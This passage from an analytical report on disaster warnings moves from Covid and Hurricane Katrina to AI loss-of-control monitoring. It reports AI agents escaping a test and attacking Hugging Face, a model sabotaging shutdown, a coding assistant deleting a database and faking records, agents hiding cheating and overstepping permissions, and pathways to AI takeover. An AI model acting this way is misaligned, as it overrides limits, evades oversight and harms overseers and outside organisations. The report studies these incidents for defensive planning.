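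In December 2021, the Lords committee's report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* found the system too centralised and too secretive. The committee wanted more emphasis on general resilience and a new office to lead it. One witness had asked "what use is simply having a list of risks that we do nothing about?" (UK Parliament). The government did not create the office, but it appointed a head of resilience and published a much fuller register in 2023. It said it had withheld information from that edition only for specific reasons such as national security (UK government's *National Risk Register*).

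The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the 2019 method for the Cabinet Office in 2021 and published its lessons in 2023. It recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk, giving more attention to how risks affect each other, and basing decisions more on impact and preparedness than on likelihood. The Inquiry endorsed all three recommendations.

Covid-19 is good evidence for using several scenarios and checking preparedness, but weaker evidence for giving less weight to likelihood. A pandemic was already first on the list, with high scores for both likelihood and impact, so giving likelihood less weight would not have moved it up. Doing so might have helped with diseases other than influenza, since officials could have considered a severe coronavirus without first deciding how probable it was.

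The government says it adopted many of the Academy's recommendations in the 2022 assessment, which included more general pandemic scenarios. Planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread, not only the respiratory one. In autumn 2025 the government held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history, and in March 2026 it published a new pandemic strategy. It has also begun testing an approach of starting from what responders can do and assessing how they would cope with a wider range of scenarios (UK government (2025)). It declined to write the single national emergency strategy that the Inquiry wanted, saying that such a strategy would be unwieldy and would conflict with the powers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

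Progress on multiple scenarios has been slow. Hine raised the problem in 2010, the Academy recommended a range of scenarios for each risk in September 2021, and the Inquiry did the same in July 2024. The Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, listed planning for multiple scenarios first among its lessons (East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025)). In July 2026 the Cabinet Office was still reviewing whether and how to build them into the method, with changes due from 2027, seventeen years after Hine's report.

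In 2026 the government raised the impact score for the loss of drinking water to the highest level, after analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected. Its guide warns that normal arrangements may fail if hundreds of thousands of people lose their supply or an outage lasts for weeks, and that evacuation might then be an option. The higher score should help the water planner argue for a second trunk main, but here too the register doesn't fund one.

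### Hurricane Pam

The British scenario was wrong in important ways. In Louisiana, officials had a scenario that was close to right.

In July 2004, emergency officials from 50 organisations met in Baton Rouge for a five-day exercise based on a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. FEMA, the American federal disaster agency, paid for the exercise. In the scenario, Pam had winds of 120 miles an hour and pushed water over the levees around New Orleans. More than a million people left their homes, and the storm destroyed at least half a million buildings.

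Katrina came ashore on 29 August 2005 with winds of about 125 miles an hour. Floodwalls broke and in places were too low, and water covered about 80% of New Orleans. More than a million people left the region in time. Tens of thousands stayed, many because they had no car, and waited for days in the Superdome stadium, at the convention centre or on raised motorway.

The exercise had produced a draft plan, dated January 2005, that covered search and rescue, medical care and shelter. The plan was unfinished when Katrina arrived. FEMA had postponed some follow-up work for lack of money, and officials were still holding workshops that summer. The exercise had also concentrated on what to do after the storm and included little on evacuating people without cars beforehand. FEMA did not order the main fleet of buses until nearly two days after landfall.

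Participants therefore had an accurate picture of the disaster, and many of them would have to respond to it, but they lacked signed contracts for buses and drivers. Even when a good scenario shows that the city will need buses, someone still has to hire them.

Thirteen months was a short time, but some things did improve. After traffic jams during Hurricane Ivan in September 2004, the state revised its plan for using both sides of the motorways for outbound traffic, and the new plan worked well when people evacuated before Katrina. As in South Korea, officials seem to have learned faster from a real event than from an imagined one.

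Pam also resembled Katrina less closely than people remember. Planners expected Pam to kill more than 60,000 people, at least thirty times as many as Katrina did. Katrina killed fewer than 2,000. Accounts of Pam usually mention the flooded city but leave out the mistaken death forecast.

### The warnings that nobody investigates

Inquiries start with a disaster and look back for warnings. They nearly always find some, because governments and researchers produce so many. To judge whether officials should have acted, one also needs to know about similar warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

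Suppose a government receives detailed warnings of 100 different catastrophes over twenty years. Five catastrophes happen, including four that it was warned about. An inquiry into those five would find that 80% came with a warning, while an official who had followed all 100 warnings would have seen only 4% come true.

Several of these false alarms were expensive. In 1976 a new swine flu killed an American soldier, and scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysing illness. In July 2009 British planners prepared for up to 65,000 deaths from another swine flu, which killed 457 people in Britain. Hine's unease about worst-case scenarios came from that experience, and ministers who remembered it had some reason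 to discount the next such scenario.

America's fifteen National Planning Scenarios are a fairer sample, because the government chose them in advance. In about two decades the country has had a hurricane and a pandemic on roughly the planned scale, and none of the twelve terrorist attacks. We should expect most events on any good list of rare events not to happen, so this doesn't show that the list was bad. But an official who had prepared fully for all fifteen scenarios would have spent most of the money on events that didn't occur.

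A list of likely disasters may look prophetic partly because people read it after some of them have happened. In December 2001 the *Houston Chronicle* reported that earlier that year FEMA had ranked a hurricane in New Orleans, an earthquake in San Francisco and a terrorist attack on New York among the likeliest and most damaging disasters the country faced. By then the attack on New York had already happened. After Katrina, two of the three had happened and the list became famous, unlike lists that had named other disasters.

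Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the evidence. Baruch Fischhoff, who later ran the fault-tree experiment, showed this in 1975 with descriptions of obscure historical events. People who had read how an event ended rated that ending as more likely than other people did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Members of an inquiry can hardly avoid the same effect when they read a 2016 report on coronaviruses.

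Acting on warnings can be worthwhile even when most of them come to nothing, provided the response costs little enough. With the invented figures above, suppose that acting on a warning costs £5 million and would halve the damage from a £600 million catastrophe. Acting on all 100 warnings would cost £500 million and save £1.2 billion from the four that proved right. If each response cost £20 million, the total would be £2 billion, and officials would do better to ignore the warnings unless they could tell which were serious.

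Some of the Inquiry's criticisms depend less on hindsight than others. The claim that officials should have foreseen a coronavirus pandemic depends partly on it, though SARS, MERS and the World Health Organization's list make the claim a strong one. Leaving most of Cygnus's recommendations unfinished after more than three years would have been a failure even if Covid-19 had never appeared, because the government had accepted that it was not ready. So would citing a SARS plan that nobody could produce. Keeping the lessons from councils was also hard to justify, because sharing them would have taken almost no money or effort.

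A better test of whether identifying a threat leads to preparation would choose the cases before their outcomes are known. Researchers could list the recommendations from every large government exercise in a given five-year period, then check two years later how many of them officials had carried out, whether or not the disaster had happened. Exercise Pegasus could be included. The government plans to publish its report this winter, and Parliament could ask in 2028 how many of the recommendations officials have carried out.

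## Watching for AI threats: indicators, threat reports and the incidents of 2026

It is easier to judge a warning method fairly when somebody wrote down the signs before the event. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a list of signs that people might be losing control of AI systems. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself.)

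Planners who start from intelligence need to watch for people who may use AI to do harm and for AI systems that may do harm nobody asked for. In the first case analysts have an adversary to study, but in the second they have to study the system itself.

### Watching the people who misuse AI

AI developers can see much of what customers do with models that run on the developers' own computers. Several search this activity for misuse, close accounts and publish threat reports. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

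This is traditional intelligence about an actor, but a developer can't see what people do with a competitor's model, or with one downloaded to their own machines. AND Magazine's *Part 2* describes an FBI alert of 13 November 2026 about hackers who use a freely available AI tool to automate break-ins. Perhaps no single developer can notice them.

Governments can combine such reports with secret sources. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in May 2025 that fully automated advanced cyber attacks were unlikely before 2027, and that skilled people would still be needed. No person directed the attack on Hugging Face in mid-2026. In British intelligence reports "unlikely" usually means a chance of about 25 to 35%, so one such event doesn't show that the judgement was careless, but a planner who took it to rule out such attacks before 2027 would have been unprepared.

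### Watching what the systems can do

A capability evaluation tests a model for dangerous skills, such as hacking or designing weapons. The largest developers set thresholds in advance and promise stronger safeguards once a model crosses one. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model can reach High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from beginning to end. Such a threshold works much like a signpost in robust decision making.

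These exams measure capability, and developers usually switch off some safeguards to find out the most a model can do. Unlike an analyst who watches an army from a distance, an evaluator can set off an attack by running the test. The attack on Hugging Face arose from an exam OpenAI was running in July, called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Thresholds also mostly determine what a company must do before it releases a model, but an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack.

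### Seven indicators and six levels

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) drew up the Institute's list in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. They apply the method of indications and warning to AI, using behaviours of AI systems as the indicators and documented cases as the indications.

| Indicator | Meaning | Example from before February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing a goal that people did not set | In a test, a Claude model overwrote new instructions to keep its old goal |
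| Manipulation | Singling out people who are easy to influence | Models learned to target vulnerable users, even when these were only 2% of the total |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs | A coding assistant deleted a live database, then made over 4,000 fake user records |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown or correction | OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
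| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Getting access, permissions or data beyond set limits | None listed |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that matches the intended one only in training | A game-playing agent trained to collect coins at the far right ran past coins placed elsewhere |
| Drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour after release | ChatGPT's answers changed between versions in 2023 |

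The framework then sorts the evidence into levels:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
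| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and the harm is on a large scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends mainly on whether people can still reverse what has happened.

Threat reports and government assessments therefore cover actors. Capability evaluations measure what AI systems can do, and the Institute's framework covers what they actually do in tests and in use.

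### Why a model's intent is poor evidence

The American military defines an indicator as information about an adversary's intention or capability. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote that definition but replace the adversary with "behaviors" in their own. This is a large change because knowing an adversary's intent helps analysts predict what it will do next, such as switching targets when defences change.

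An analyst who searched OpenAI in early July for hostile intent towards Hugging Face would have found none. The agents were working on a hard exam and went looking for the answers. A Hugging Face employee who helped to reconstruct the attack concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). A threat is usually defined as having both capability and intent, so the agents, which had only capability, would have ranked near the bottom of a list of threats.

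Many models write out their reasoning as they work, leaving a kind of evidence that human suspects rarely provide. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) records that one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. In another incident, a Claude model reasoned that an action was "not okay" if the internet was real, then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead.

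These notes read like confessions, but it is hard to know how much weight to give them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research showing that models don't always disclose their reasoning, and that they behave better when their notes show signs of recognising a test. The testers had also told the Claude model that it had no internet access, so they were partly responsible for its mistaken conclusion.

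A model's behaviour also changes with its instructions. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised the computers around it during the exam. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. A human saboteur with a grudge would not become that much safer if given different instructions. Analysts can't record the behaviour as a fixed fact about the model, because it depends on both the model and its setting.

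How often a model does something is more useful evidence than what it seems to want. Developers can run the same model thousands of times, which no police force can do with a suspect. In July Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a developer who checked 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of finding one, and would have needed about 70,000 for a 95% chance. (The rate was presumably much higher among runs that had internet access by mistake.)

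### Tests have given early warning

The best argument for watching AI systems is that dangerous behaviour has appeared in tests before it appeared in the world. In 2023 testers found that GPT-4 would lie to a person it had hired to solve a CAPTCHA. OpenAI's September 2024 safety report on its o1 model described a hacking test whose target failed to start. The model found a mistake in how the testers had set up the surrounding system and used it to get the answer.

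The o1 case resembled the Hugging Face attack on a much smaller scale. In both, a model faced a task it could not complete as intended and took the answer from somewhere it was not supposed to reach. OpenAI published the o1 case, which was harmless, 22 months before the harmful one. In December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME agent noted attempts at unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

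OpenAI also had more specific signs in the weeks before the attack:

| Date (2026) | Sign |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message asking other agents for a file, although they are supposed to work separately |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to agents in ExploitGym |
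| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocks out an internal service, and staff find that someone or something has taken it over |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |

On 27 June the staff on duty advised that the test did not have to stop. Stopping it then, and waiting until OpenAI understood the messages, would have delayed the test but probably prevented the attack two weeks later.

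Defenders of warning methods can fairly say that the organisation had the signs and failed to use them, as the 9/11 Commission found about al-Qaeda. Another team had seen some of the agents' messages in May, but the leaders who dealt with the break-in on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. Grabo's rule that a warning has to reach someone who can act on it applies within companies as well as governments.

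Hindsight makes this look easier than it was. OpenAI concedes that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, describing signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Judging the May signs fairly would require knowing how many equally odd events came to nothing. The decision of 27 June is harder to excuse, because staff had correctly worked out what the agents were doing.

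### Slower than the agents

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained it, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July and concerned a break-in on its network. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). If the agents had not also broken into OpenAI's network, the company might have taken much longer to recognise them.

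Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Someone checking once an hour would have found about 160 new actions each time, on average.

Other incidents took longer to find:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Nine days from the start |
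| OpenAI agent opens non-public Medicare files in Australia | June | August | One to three months |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Late July | About three months for the earliest |

There was a further delay in the Medicare case, which Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists among the year's incidents. OpenAI reportedly told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days after learning of the incident. Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing old records after OpenAI's disclosure, and later disclosed a fourth. Such a review can identify an incident's victims but comes too late to prevent it. In one of the first three cases, a harmful software package was online for about an hour and ran on fifteen real systems.

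The delays were avoidable. None of the tests had real-time monitoring, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). OpenAI later ran the review system from its customer products on records of the attack, and the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many harmless actions the system would flag in an ordinary week. Waking an engineer would be too slow when agents act every 22 seconds, so the monitor would have to pause the test automatically.

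After the summer, developers moved quickly to lock down their test environments. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control still lags behind what the models can do.

### What outsiders can see

A government watching for these events would depend heavily on the companies. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the American AI policy institute IAPS, argues that the attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the AI laws of California, Illinois and New York. In a commentary by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research points out that companies also face less pressure to disclose an incident that harms nobody outside the company. In September OpenAI said it was reviewing how it reports such events, after an unreported breakout in the spring led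 to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany (MLex, *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks*, 2026).

OpenAI asked Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI models, to investigate the attack independently, but according to Fortune (2026) it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the signs in late May and the decision of 27 June, so the investigation could not settle whether OpenAI should have acted on them.

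The Loss of Control Observatory, which the British government's AI Security Institute funds, tries to watch from outside by collecting reports that users post on the social network X. It logged more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The increase may be real, but it may also reflect publicity about Hugging Face, which could have led users to post about odd behaviour they would otherwise have ignored. The method also can't detect an agent that escapes from a company's private test, because no user is there to report it.

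### Which level was it?

On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology applied its framework to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and to a third set that Britain's AI Security Institute had observed in its own tests. Published counts of the unsanctioned actions in those tests vary between 17 and 19. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

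The Institute placed all of this at Level 2, although its own criteria support a higher level. Two indicators in the same system are enough for Level 3, and the Institute found both unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation in the Hugging Face attack. It found three indicators in the British case, which meets one of the criteria for Level 4. Later in August, METR and Redwood reported that agents had disguised their cheating in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, though the disguise was meant for an automated scorer, not for people.

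The Institute could defend a lower rating. All the incidents began in tests, not in products customers were using. The framework is also unclear about whether a case must meet one Level 4 criterion or several. If one is enough, the coding assistant that deleted a database in 2025 had already reached Level 4, since it concealed a mistake that did measurable harm. That rating seems too high for an event its operators contained quickly.

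Reversibility is probably the best guide to the attack's level. OpenAI began shutting down the agents' activity within hours of the alert on 19 July and had stopped all use of the model by 25 July, so people could still regain control once they knew they had lost it. This is evidence against Level 4 and leaves Level 3 as the closest fit. For the same reason, the attack was not a loss of control in the strict sense, although the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Hindustan Times, calls it a significant loss of control.

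A warning scale is of little use if careful readers can assign three different levels to the same facts. The Institute could test its scale by giving descriptions of past incidents to several groups and comparing the levels they choose. It would then know which criteria to rewrite.

### Who had described it beforehand?

Several documents had described this kind of event before July 2026, mostly from scenarios or tests. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorted twelve loss-of-control scenarios by severity. The Hugging Face attack probably belongs in its mildest class, "deviation", which covers harm too small to count as a national emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) proposed responses for a system that operates outside human control, and separated accidental cases from adversarial ones. The Institute also ran two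 exercises in 2025 about a loss of control at an AI company.

Threat reports covered only part of the threat. Anthropic's report of November 2025 showed that an AI could do most of the work in a hacking campaign, but a human group had chosen the targets. A planner who relied on that report would have prepared for better-equipped human spies. OpenAI's o1 test gave better warning, because the model had departed from the intended way of doing its task without anyone telling it to.

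Three of the behaviours that the Institute listed in February under unauthorised resource acquisition happened in July: reaching restricted networks, gaining extra permissions and taking data out. The list also includes AI systems working together to escape security controls, and METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and about 700 that joined the attack. The list came from expert meetings, interviews and exercises, with published tests as examples.

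Yet this was the only one of the seven indicators for which the paper listed no example, though two cases filed under other headings arguably fit. In August the Institute found that it was the only indicator all the incidents shared. A planner who had ranked the seven by the evidence collected before then would have put it last, so in this case experts who reasoned about what could happen did better than a ranking by past cases would have.

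The list deserves somewhat less credit than this suggests, because its indicators are so broad that almost any bad behaviour fits one of them. Narrower indicators would be easier to act on. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the exam but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the attack. OpenAI could have listed these tasks before the exam began and limited how long an agent could keep trying.

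## Building AI catastrophe scenarios and working back from consequences

Testers saw small versions of the July attack before it happened, but nobody has seen an AI system try to wipe out humanity, or a society hand over so many decisions that people no longer control it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report said that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Planners can start before the first signs appear by working back from the harm, tracing the steps that lead to it, writing out possible futures or rehearsing a crisis.

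### Working back from extinction

In 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

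Their threshold was so strict that the collapse of civilisation didn't meet it. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks even a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

The team looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. It concluded that even the world's entire nuclear arsenal would probably leave survivors. It could not rule out extinction through engineered disease or an extreme, deliberate change to the climate, although either would be immensely difficult and neither could happen by accident. The team then worked out what an AI would need in order to succeed. The right-hand column below applies the Idaho engineers' habit of looking for steps that defenders can block:

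| What the AI would need | Where people could intervene |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | Testing models for harmful goals before giving them power |
| Control of the physical systems that create the threat | Keeping those systems off networks and requiring several people to authorise their use |
| Human helpers, and enough secrecy to finish | Checking who orders dangerous materials; monitoring what AI systems do |
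| The ability to keep going without people | Keeping power and repairs dependent on human workers |

An AI would need all four, so blocking any one would be enough. But planners shouldn't treat them as independent barriers, because an AI that is good at deceiving people would probably also be better at gaining control of machinery.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI which had taken control could keep it for as long as its plan took. If so, survivors in remote places are less of a safeguard than Vermeer suggests. The argument depends on the AI being able to maintain itself indefinitely, which RAND counts as one of the obstacles. It is still a good reason to set the threshold earlier, at the last point from which people could recover. AI could also do enormous damage without killing everyone, as The Sociable's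 *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) notes in its account of RAND's report.

The analysis also covers only three known dangers, so it can't rule out a fourth. This gap weakens its conclusions more than its recommendations. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. The first three would be worthwhile even if no AI tried to harm anyone.

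### Following one pathway from hazard to harm

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that most warnings about AI and extinction are vague about how it would happen. Chin takes six risks, describes each on seven dimensions, and draws a pathway from a hazard to an event and then to its consequences. A hazard here can be a model's capabilities, because the same skill may do good or harm. These are the entries for losing control of AI gradually and suddenly:

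| Dimension | Question | Gradual loss | Sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean harm? | No | Either |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something harmful, or fail at something useful? | Either | Succeeds |
| Entity | Do people act, or AI, or both? | Any of these | AI |
| Polarity | Is one agent involved, or many? | Many | One |
| Linearity | Does harm follow a simple chain, or feedback and cascades? | Feedback and cascades | Simple chain |
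| Reach | Does harm stay with those involved, or spill over? | Stays | Stays |
| Order | Is the harm direct, or a reaction to an earlier effect? | Either | Direct |

Chin's summary table differs from the text on gradual loss, listing competency as "succeeds" and order as "direct". Some of the labels are also debatable. Chin's example of sudden loss ends in human extinction, which would not be limited to those involved.

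Chin uses the dimensions to describe risks that people already discuss, but a planner could also use the 192 combinations they allow to look for new ones. None of the six risks, for instance, is specifically about AI that fails at its work. If fifty water companies used the same model to control chlorine, and it made the same mistake in all of them on the same day, several million people could drink unsafe water even though nobody intended it and no AI escaped control.

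The pathway for gradual loss starts with AI that is good at many kinds of work. Companies adopt it widely, it replaces workers, and people who can no longer earn a living can't meet their basic needs and lose control over their lives. Chin thinks it would be hard to intervene at the start, because most people want capable AI. The better opportunities to intervene come later, in managing how society adopts it and making sure people's needs are met.

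Drawing the steps makes it easier to argue about them. A government could tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income, which would break the link between losing a job and going hungry. But Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment" that states serve their citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes. A state that needed neither might in time cut the payments, and people would have little power to stop it. Chin's pathway does not include that step or any probabilities, and Chin says that each pathway shows only one way a risk could develop.

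Chin cites the "flash crash" of May 2010 as a precedent. American share prices fell and rebounded within half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion of value. The crash took minutes but followed years of growth in automated trading, so it shows how a slow change can lead to a sudden failure. It is a poor guide to how such a failure would end, because share prices recovered but people who had lost their influence might not get it back.

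### Five worlds in 2030

A pathway follows one risk, whereas the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes whole possible futures so that British officials can test policies on anything from schools to defence.

The office built its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts, partly by morphological analysis. It chose five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations, removed the implausible ones to leave 13, and had experts vote for the five most varied and informative. The 2026 edition has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5:

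| World | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A capability score of 1 still means AI well beyond today's. A high security score means people keep AI under control and limit its misuse. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything from 2029. The leading system has hidden goals that it acquired by accident in training. Officials racing China dismiss warnings and let it run critical services.

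The office publishes its scores, so anyone can check which combinations of progress and security its five worlds leave out. Where progress slows, security is good in one world (Slow Burn) and poor in the other (Open Frontier). Security is good in both worlds where progress continues at its present pace, and poor in the only world where progress accelerates (Take-Off). The set therefore has no world in which AI roughly matches an average person and often escapes control, and none in which AI surpasses experts and stays safe, though both seem possible. A department that tested its plans only against these five worlds might assume that moderate progress brings good control.

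The Open Frontier scenario at least includes loss of control that doesn't involve superhuman AI, so officials are less likely to assume the two always go together. In this scenario, operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then run many copies of themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown. A milder version of this happened less than a month after the office published the scenarios, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

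The office gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, and leaves out any action by the British government so that departments can test their own policies. It suggests choosing a preferred future and working back to the steps that would lead there, or asking what officials would need to measure to know which future was coming. A department can learn that a plan would fail in the Take-Off scenario, but not how much to spend on preventing that failure.

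### AI 2027 and its marks so far

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, takes the opposite approach and follows a single future almost month by month. A fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research, and by late 2027 its best system is secretly working towards goals of its own. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company slows down and regains control, and another in which it keeps racing China and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

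The story contains many dates and numbers that readers can check. For example, it predicted that AI agents would score 85% on a well-known test of fixing software by the middle of 2025, and the best actual score that summer was about 75%. In February 2026, its authors graded the predictions for 2025. They found that the measurable quantities had moved at very roughly 65% of the story's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

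At 65% of the pace, two years of the story would take about three. The story has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, which would move to about March 2028 if that pace held. The pace may change, because the later events depend on AI speeding up AI research, and a small error in the estimated speedup would shift their dates a great deal. The authors had also chosen 2027 as the most likely single year, and their median estimates were somewhat later.

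These are respectable results for a detailed forecast, even allowing for self-grading. But nothing catastrophic happens in the part graded so far. Being roughly right about test scores in 2025 is weak evidence that an AI will develop hidden goals or that a company would ignore the signs.

### The Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants, unlike readers of a scenario, have to make decisions. They played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

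They first learn of a huge cyber attack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are happening abroad, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later in the story, they learn that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

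The participants' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed:

| Suspected culprit | What participants thought it would require |
|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and moving forces to deter further action, for instance near Taiwan |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Working with China at once to lock down networks |

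The country can hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it in the same week. Participants therefore wanted a way to trace such attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres the attacker might have reached and strengthening critical infrastructure's defences, much as the water planner chose tankers. In every run they wanted a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, backups for essential services, and a private channel to China about rogue AI. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

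The participant table lists 50 people, 17 of them current or former government officials. One group consisted entirely of officials, while nine of the twelve people in another were junior analysts. Agreement between such different groups is some reason to take their requests seriously.

However, the exercise's design partly produced its main finding, because hiding the culprit and then revealing a surprising one will make participants want better ways to identify culprits. The attack on Hugging Face suggests they were right to want them, since the company disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. But in that case the developer recognised its own agents, whereas RAND's participants mostly imagined a government investigation.

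The exercises also can't show whether the requested capabilities would work, because participants never had them. Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again and let some groups trace the attack quickly. If those groups still gave conflicting advice, faster tracing would look less valuable.

### What the EU asks developers to imagine

In Europe, AI companies can now use scenarios to help show that they obey the law. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Meta declined to sign the Code, which is voluntary, according to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

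A developer that signs the safety chapter has to look for "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that could stem from its model. It considers five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must always assess four particular risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber attacks
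- harmful manipulation of people

The developer then writes scenarios for each risk it has identified. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), it next uses these scenarios and the evidence it has gathered to model how the risk could lead to harm. It has to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) allows a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule the risk out. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and if the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

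This is close to Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, and it obliges a company to consider harms that have never happened. Its weak point is coverage, because the Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail but no grid or other procedure that would reveal gaps. A developer could write one careful scenario about a stolen model and none about its own staff misconfiguring a model.

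The Future of Life Institute compared AI companies in November 2025 and found their practices uneven. One developer held workshops with experts to think of new catastrophic outcomes, and designed new tests if they found any. Another had no explicit process for finding unknown risks. The institute could find no public safety framework for three companies.

### Do vivid stories crowd out likelier harms?

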